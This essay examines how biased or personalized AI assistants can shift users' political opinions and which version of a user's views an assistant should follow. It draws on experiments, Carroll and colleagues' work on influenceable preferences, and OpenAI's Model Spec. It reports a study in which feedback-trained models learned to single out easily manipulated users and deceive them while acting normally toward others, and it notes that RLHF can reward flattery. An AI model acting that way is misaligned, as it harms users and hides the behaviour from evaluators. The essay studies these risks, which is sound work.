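### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant that helps Dana write a letter to her representative may influence her without arguing with her. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a model the researchers had set up to favor one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that more than 1,500 people took part and that those with a biased assistant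 were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

Participants' own opinions seem to have moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had written with the model that favored social media thought social media was good for society. People who had written without a biased model were about evenly divided, and 33 percent of them thought it wasn't.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in March 2026 with two experiments on political issues, including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. The abstract that beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces says that the attitudes of people who used the assistant moved toward its position. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions,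 Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, or 12.5 points out of 100, slightly more than the persuasive conversations achieved. (The issues and participants were different, so the comparison is rough.)

Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Telling them about the bias before or after the writing task didn't help, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Reading ready-made arguments had less effect than writing with the assistant, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, perhaps because people come to believe what they write themselves.

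*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a further explanation. People accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only from those the assistant suggested. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers. If Dana has six considerations for the heating subsidy and four against, an assistant that suggests only the four against could lead her to write a letter opposing it. She would agree with every sentence, but the letter would misrepresent her overall view.

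Both sets of experiments measured opinions in a survey after the writing task, so they don't show how long the changes last. The assistants also pushed the same position on every user. An assistant that adapted to each user would presumably suggest ideas from the side it inferred the user was on.

### Five days of relationship advice

Most experiments test a single conversation, but people use assistants for months. Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to chatbots that received summaries of earlier conversations, a summary of an intake survey, or no personal information.

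In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session (by about 0.19 standard deviations) and rated it as more competent and more useful. People noticed the personalization, but it made no clear difference to any of these trends. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure was the main cause. However, every group talked to a chatbot, so the changes may also have come from people getting used to the daily surveys.

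After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the group with the survey summary.

The number of personal details that people revealed also rose in every group, and it rose faster with the chatbot that had memory. People didn't report being more open with that chatbot, so they may not have realized they were revealing more. An assistant that remembers Dana may therefore collect more information about her, including her politics. But the trial didn't measure whether anyone's political opinions changed.

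### How a mistaken record could become accurate

The following example is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose Dana's support for a carbon tax is 50 on a 100-point scale, but her assistant has recorded it as 60. It chooses facts and arguments that suit a mild supporter. Each conversation about the tax closes a tenth of the gap between her view and the record, so that after n conversations

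Dana's view = 60 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ

| Conversations | Dana's view | Error in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 56.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 58.8 | 1.2 |

After ten conversations, the error is about a third of what it was, although the record has never changed. If the company checked its memory system by asking Dana for her opinion, the system would seem to become more accurate over time. Asking her regularly and updating the record wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the record also moved a tenth of the way toward Dana's opinion each time, the two would converge at 55. The record would then be correct, but her opinion would have shifted by half of the original error.

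The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the influence fades. Suppose 40 percent of any shift remains after a month, roughly as in the British experiments. If Dana discussed the tax once a month, her view would never rise above about 51.6, because most of each shift would fade before the next conversation. If she discussed it every day and the influence faded at a steady rate, her view would end up at about 58.

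There is experimental evidence for only some links in this chain. Assistants can store something that misses the user's point, as ChatGPT did with vaccination. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) finds that AI help distorts how readers see a writer's opinions, so assistants could also misread text that they helped to write. But these examples don't show how often assistants record political views wrongly, or by how much.

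The next link, that stored information about a user changes an assistant's answers, has the best support. The effect varies by model and topic, and several models' answers about climate change shifted little or not at all. There is also good evidence that slanted answers and suggestions can change people's opinions, but in those experiments researchers deliberately made the AI take a side. An assistant that merely assumes Dana supports the tax might have a much weaker effect. The figure of a tenth of the gap in the example is invented.

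It is less clear whether small shifts accumulate over many conversations. The closest evidence comes from a nonpolitical task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3 percent where it agreed. Working with the AI also made people's own judgments more biased. This result may not carry over to politics, because people rarely have strong feelings about such judgments, and friends, news and party leaders pull their political opinions in other directions.

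None of these experiments tracked both a stored record and the user's opinions over time, so the last step, in which the record comes to look accurate because the user has changed, remains untested. A company could test it without planting false information by leaving the stored political views out of conversations with a randomly chosen group of users and asking all users for their opinions every few months. If users moved closer to their records only when the assistant was using those records, that would suggest the records were shaping their opinions.

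## Arguments about which version of a person's views to follow

Even a company with a perfect record of Dana's opinions would have to decide which of them its assistant should follow. Suppose she has told the assistant four times this year how many refugees the country should admit, on a scale from 0 (far fewer than now) to 10 (far more). She answered 7 in March, 8 in June, 7 in September and 2 in December, the day after she read about a crime committed by a refugee. That same day in December, she finds a petition to halve refugee admissions, which her party supports, and asks the assistant whether the petition fits her views.

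The table lists six targets the assistant could use and shows which of the five conditions for a usable target is most in doubt for each.

| Target | Does the petition fit Dana's views? | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Latest answer (2) | Yes | The view lasts |
| Average answer (6) | No | She had a view before anyone asked |
| Basic values | It depends how she weighs them | Her values and opinions are connected |
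| Considered opinion | Unknown | The answer doesn't depend on how she reaches it |
| Party's position | Yes | The view is her own |
| No target | The assistant leaves that to her | None, because it assumes nothing about her |

### The latest answer or the average

The argument for following the latest answer is that Dana in December is the person asking, and nobody else is entitled to say what she thinks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the intuition behind this target without endorsing it. The intuition is that only the current self should judge each moment, because that self is living through it.

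Most changed answers don't stay changed, so Dana will probably be back near 7 by March. A defender could reply that this matters only if the assistant stores the answer, because if Dana wants to sign today, her current view is the relevant one, and that people are allowed to do things they later regret.

An average is the better guide if the December answer was a passing reaction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They regard picking the same option 75 percent of the time as a measurable weak preference, and think that training a model on it can be defensible. Dana favored admitting more refugees in three of four answers, so she would only just qualify. But they exclude people who have no preference, and answers that vary with the wording or order of the questions.

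Those exclusions matter because even random answers have an average. The assistant can partly solve this by also storing the spread of the answers, since 7, 8, 7 and 2 have the same average as four answers of 6 but are much less consistent. An average also reacts slowly to a real change of mind. If Dana answered 2 again in March and June, her average would fall to 5.2 in March and 4.7 in June, so it would take half a year to reflect which side she was on.

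### Values, reflection and party

Dana's basic values might explain why her answers vary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. It suggests that AI systems should learn the concepts people use to judge things and how people weigh those concepts against each other. An assistant that knew Dana's values could also estimate her view of a refugee policy she had never heard of.

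But suppose Dana cares a great deal about both helping people in danger and public safety. Her values then support either answer, and in any case people's values are only weakly linked to which of their opinions last. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some values can't be measured on a common scale, but the usual formula for learning from ratings assumes they can. If Dana would sign the petition half the time, the formula gives signing and not signing equal scores, as if she were indifferent. To tell whether she is indifferent or torn, we could make the petition slightly more attractive, for example by having it ask for a slightly smaller cut. An indifferent person should then sign, but someone torn between compassion and safety would probably still be torn.

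One alternative is to give each option a range of scores. If signing the petition is worth anywhere from −5 to +4 to Dana, and not signing is worth 0, neither option is better. The range represents Dana's views more accurately, but the assistant can't determine from it what to say about the petition.

Following people's considered opinions is supposed to settle such conflicts, because people have had a chance to think them through. Dana, for example, might decide after a weekend of discussion that one crime is little evidence about refugees in general. Fishkin defends using considered opinions in public consultation. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

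But she hasn't had that weekend. Its result would depend on the briefing and the group, and might fade within months. One reply is that the assistant can offer her the crime figures and let her do the thinking.

The argument for following a party is that it saves people from studying every issue. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied California's 1988 ballot measures on insurance reform. He found that voters who knew little about the details but knew which measure the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. Dana could use her party's position on refugees in the same way.

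But Lupia's finding is about information that voters chose to use, and Dana hasn't said that she trusts her party on refugees. Her first three answers suggest she doesn't. If the assistant followed the party anyway, it would replace her view with a stereotype, as some models already do when a user's stated opinion conflicts with a political label. The party's position is a reasonable target only if she gives it as her reason.

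### When the assistant can change the preference

So far Dana's answers have varied for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. Carroll and colleagues study the harder case in which the system can change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. In their model, a person's current preferences give each action a score. If those preferences change, the same action gets a different score, and someone has to choose whose scores count:

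earlier rule: total = sum of each day's score, judged by Dana on day 1

current rule: total = sum of each day's score, judged by Dana on that day

later rule: total = sum of each day's score, judged by Dana after the last day

Their main example is a man, Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The same structure applies to Dana. Suppose a news assistant can send her either ordinary news, which she always scores 0, or alarming stories about refugees. At first she dislikes the alarming stories and scores a day of them −10. But after one day of them she becomes alarmed, wants more, and scores each later day +10.

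| Days of alarming stories | Earlier rule | Current rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| 2 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | −30 | +10 | +30 |
| 10 | −100 | +80 | +100 |

Only the earlier rule protects Dana from being changed. The later rule rewards changing her from the first day, because it counts only the changed Dana's judgment. The current rule counts the first day as a loss, but two days of satisfaction outweigh it.

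It doesn't always do so. If the company had learned Dana's preferences during an alarmed week, the earlier rule would favor keeping her alarmed, even if she later calmed down and wanted it to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking her again every few months might not help, because a person who has been kept alarmed may ask for more of the same.

Following a person's original preferences can even push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, then keep him at it while he was miserable.

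Common training methods resemble these rules. Recommendation systems that maximize clicks are close to the current rule, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to the later rule because raters judge a response after reading it, which means a response can earn a high score by flattering them or hiding its faults. A developer who learned Dana's preferences once and then trained an assistant to satisfy them over long conversations would be using something like the earlier rule.

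Planning over a shorter period removes some of the incentive. If the system in the news example looks only one or two days ahead, the current rule gives it no reason to alarm Dana. But clickbait attracts people immediately and makes them lose trust later, so a short-sighted system would choose it and one that planned further ahead might not.

A more basic problem is that the scores don't show which changes are bad. If the alarming stories were replaced with accurate reports that Dana finds unpleasant at first and is later glad to have read, every number in the table could stay the same, yet many people would now say the assistant had educated her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right rule may depend on facts the formal model leaves out.

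"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should follow when it can change them, and finds that each either permits influence people might object to or is too cautious. One rule judges the AI's actions by the preferences a user would have had without it. This seems attractive for politics, but nobody can observe those preferences. A company could withhold personalization from a random group of users to estimate how opinions develop without it on average, but this wouldn't show how a particular user's opinions would have developed. The rule also gives the AI no credit for helping a user reach a better-informed view than they would have reached alone.

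Another rule, which they propose themselves, allows only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

score of acting ≥ score of doing nothing, for every set of preferences she could come to have

This would stop both the alarming stories and the accurate reports, because the original Dana objects to both. In many of their examples, doing nothing is the only behavior that passes.

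In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally toward the rest. Because the users were simulated, the result doesn't show how often this happens with real people, but it suggests that a company testing on typical users could miss this manipulation.

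The formal model also assumes that the person's preferences at each moment are known, but the choices in the kidney study didn't reveal them. Keswani and colleagues think the preference an AI should follow depends on why the person changed. If Dana answered 2 in December only because she was having a bad day, her underlying view didn't change, and averaging her answers is fine. If the news assistant manipulated her into that answer, an average would still count it as a quarter of her opinion.

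### Following a role instead of a preference

An assistant can avoid choosing among Dana's opinions by using none of them as a target. It would explain what the petition asks for, give the main arguments on each side, and leave the decision to her. OpenAI took roughly this position when it presented an earlier Model Spec and promised help without an agenda.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more general argument for a target of this kind. They reject the idea that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, because it treats preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context and other people. When preferences change or conflict, it's unclear what the AI should do. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant the ideal of a good assistant.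 The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards, which could differ between systems.

This fits how we judge people in similar jobs. We expect a reference librarian to be accurate, discreet and willing to find books Dana might disagree with. A librarian can meet those standards whether or not Dana has a settled view on refugees. We don't expect the librarian to work out her deepest views on the subject, and we would be uneasy if the librarian chose books for her on that basis.

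One objection is that a good assistant does what the client wants, so it still matters whether the client has coherent views. If Dana asks her assistant to pick the candidate closest to her on refugees, it has to know what she thinks about them. The objection is correct, but the assistant's role also includes standards for what to do when it doesn't know. A competent human assistant given four conflicting instructions would ask which one to follow.

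Getting people to agree on the standards is a more serious problem. If researchers surveyed people about how an assistant should handle politics, many would be answering questions they had never considered, and the wording would affect their answers as much as it does on any other unfamiliar policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for principles that people could accept from their different positions. This is better than averaging survey answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the underlying judgments are stable. Until such agreements exist, companies write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda rather than a decisive case.

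Informing Dana also influences her, because the assistant has to decide which arguments are the main ones and which to present first. People who see reasons on both sides may answer based on whichever they read last. Still, a company can check one explanation of the petition for balance and give it to everyone, which is much easier than checking millions of personalized ones. The approach works less well for an agent that has to act. A digital twin voting on refugee admissions can't present both sides, so its only neutral option is not to vote.

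### What the Model Spec tells models to follow

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec combines several of these targets. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America). This target is broader than a person's latest instruction, but OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within limits that it sets itself.

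According to a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people in situations they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. To avoid both problems, a model can, for example, point out that someone might later regret sending an angry email. If Dana asked for help with an angry post in support of the petition, the assistant could mention her earlier answers before writing it.

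The section on memory limits how a model may use those answers. KIberblick reports that a model should not use stored information merely because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misinterpreted or wrong for the audience. If Dana asks for a message to her colleagues about a charity run for refugees, her views on admissions don't belong in it. The model should also fully and correctly answer questions about how it used such information. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

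That last standard is demanding. On the refugee question, it would require an assistant either to give Dana the same answer it would give someone it knew nothing about, or to show her that answer alongside the one tailored to her.

### When to act, ask again or abstain

The Spec tells models to disclose an assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In one of its examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. This guidance, together with the repeated and reworded questions that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for training data, suggests a rule for political opinions. An assistant should act on a recorded opinion only if the person has confirmed it on different days and in different words, and a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise it should ask again, or abstain if asking doesn't help.

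For Dana, confirmation might mean getting the same side from "admit more refugees" in March and "resettle more people who have fled wars" in June. The second part of the rule is a comparison of costs. If p is the chance that the record is right, and asking would reveal her view, the assistant should act without asking when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

Three of her four answers agree, so we can take p to be 0.75. Acting is then worthwhile only if a mistake would be less than four times as bad as asking a question. Choosing which argument about refugees to explain first probably meets that test, but signing the petition in her name certainly doesn't.

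The value of p depends on the unresolved dispute about why people's answers vary. After three matching answers and no others, p is about 63 percent if most people guess, but about 98 percent if the variation comes from noisy questions. In the first case, the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as asking, and in the second, whenever it would be more than roughly 40 times as bad. If most people guess, a user would have to give the same side seven times before the assistant could be 95 percent sure. Few users would put up with that for every issue, so the rule would leave the assistant with very few political opinions to act on.

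Some people would call that a defect, because an assistant that keeps asking doesn't save the effort that personalization is meant to save. But much of the political help people want doesn't require a recorded opinion, and when a decision does require one, Dana will usually be there to give it. The rule causes the most difficulty for agents that act in her absence, whose mistakes are also the hardest to undo.

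When a person's answers conflict, the assistant can abstain from choosing between them instead of asking again. If Dana says 7 one week and 2 the next, another question won't produce a clearer answer. The assistant could say that she seems torn and explain what the petition would do for each of the things she cares about.

### Asking too much and overriding too much

Asking Dana about refugees seven times might give her an opinion she wouldn't otherwise have had. Honest questions seem to change people's views much less than false feedback does. But questions about related issues can make people more consistent, and an assistant would ask questions far more often than pollsters do. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a question is an action that can change the person. They also admit that it can be hard to define "doing nothing" for a real system. The phrase may have little meaning for an assistant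 in daily use.

The assistant can limit the problem by asking only when a decision requires it, accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer, and not reminding her of earlier answers before she responds. Holding back those answers seems to conflict with being open about what it has stored, but it could show her the record after she responds and point out any difference. A company could test the objection by randomly varying how often assistants ask about an issue and checking whether users who are asked more often end up with firmer or different opinions.

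The opposite worry is paternalism. If Dana says 2 today and the assistant acts on 6, it has overruled an adult on a political question by assuming it knows her views better than she does. People who claim to know what voters really want don't have an encouraging record, and a company that did this for millions of users would have a great deal of power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants to avoid concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

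The objection is right about instructions. If Dana asks for a letter supporting the petition, the assistant should write one, though it may first mention that she felt differently in September. Mowshowitz similarly reads the Spec as saying that the AI should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. But the objection is weaker when the assistant only doubts a stored opinion. An assistant that declines to treat the 2 she gave in December as her permanent view hasn't overruled her, because she never said it was permanent. Saving it as a lasting trait would arguably be more presumptuous.

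The hardest case is when Dana has asked to be overruled. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Dana might have said in September, "Don't help me sign anything about refugees right after I've read the news." If the assistant refused to help her in December, it would follow that instruction but break her new one. The paper's formal model can't settle this because it can't directly represent a preference about which of one's own preferences should take priority. A short delay may be the best compromise. The assistant could remind Dana of what she said and offer to bring the petition back the next day. If she still wanted to sign it immediately, she could cancel her September instruction in one message.
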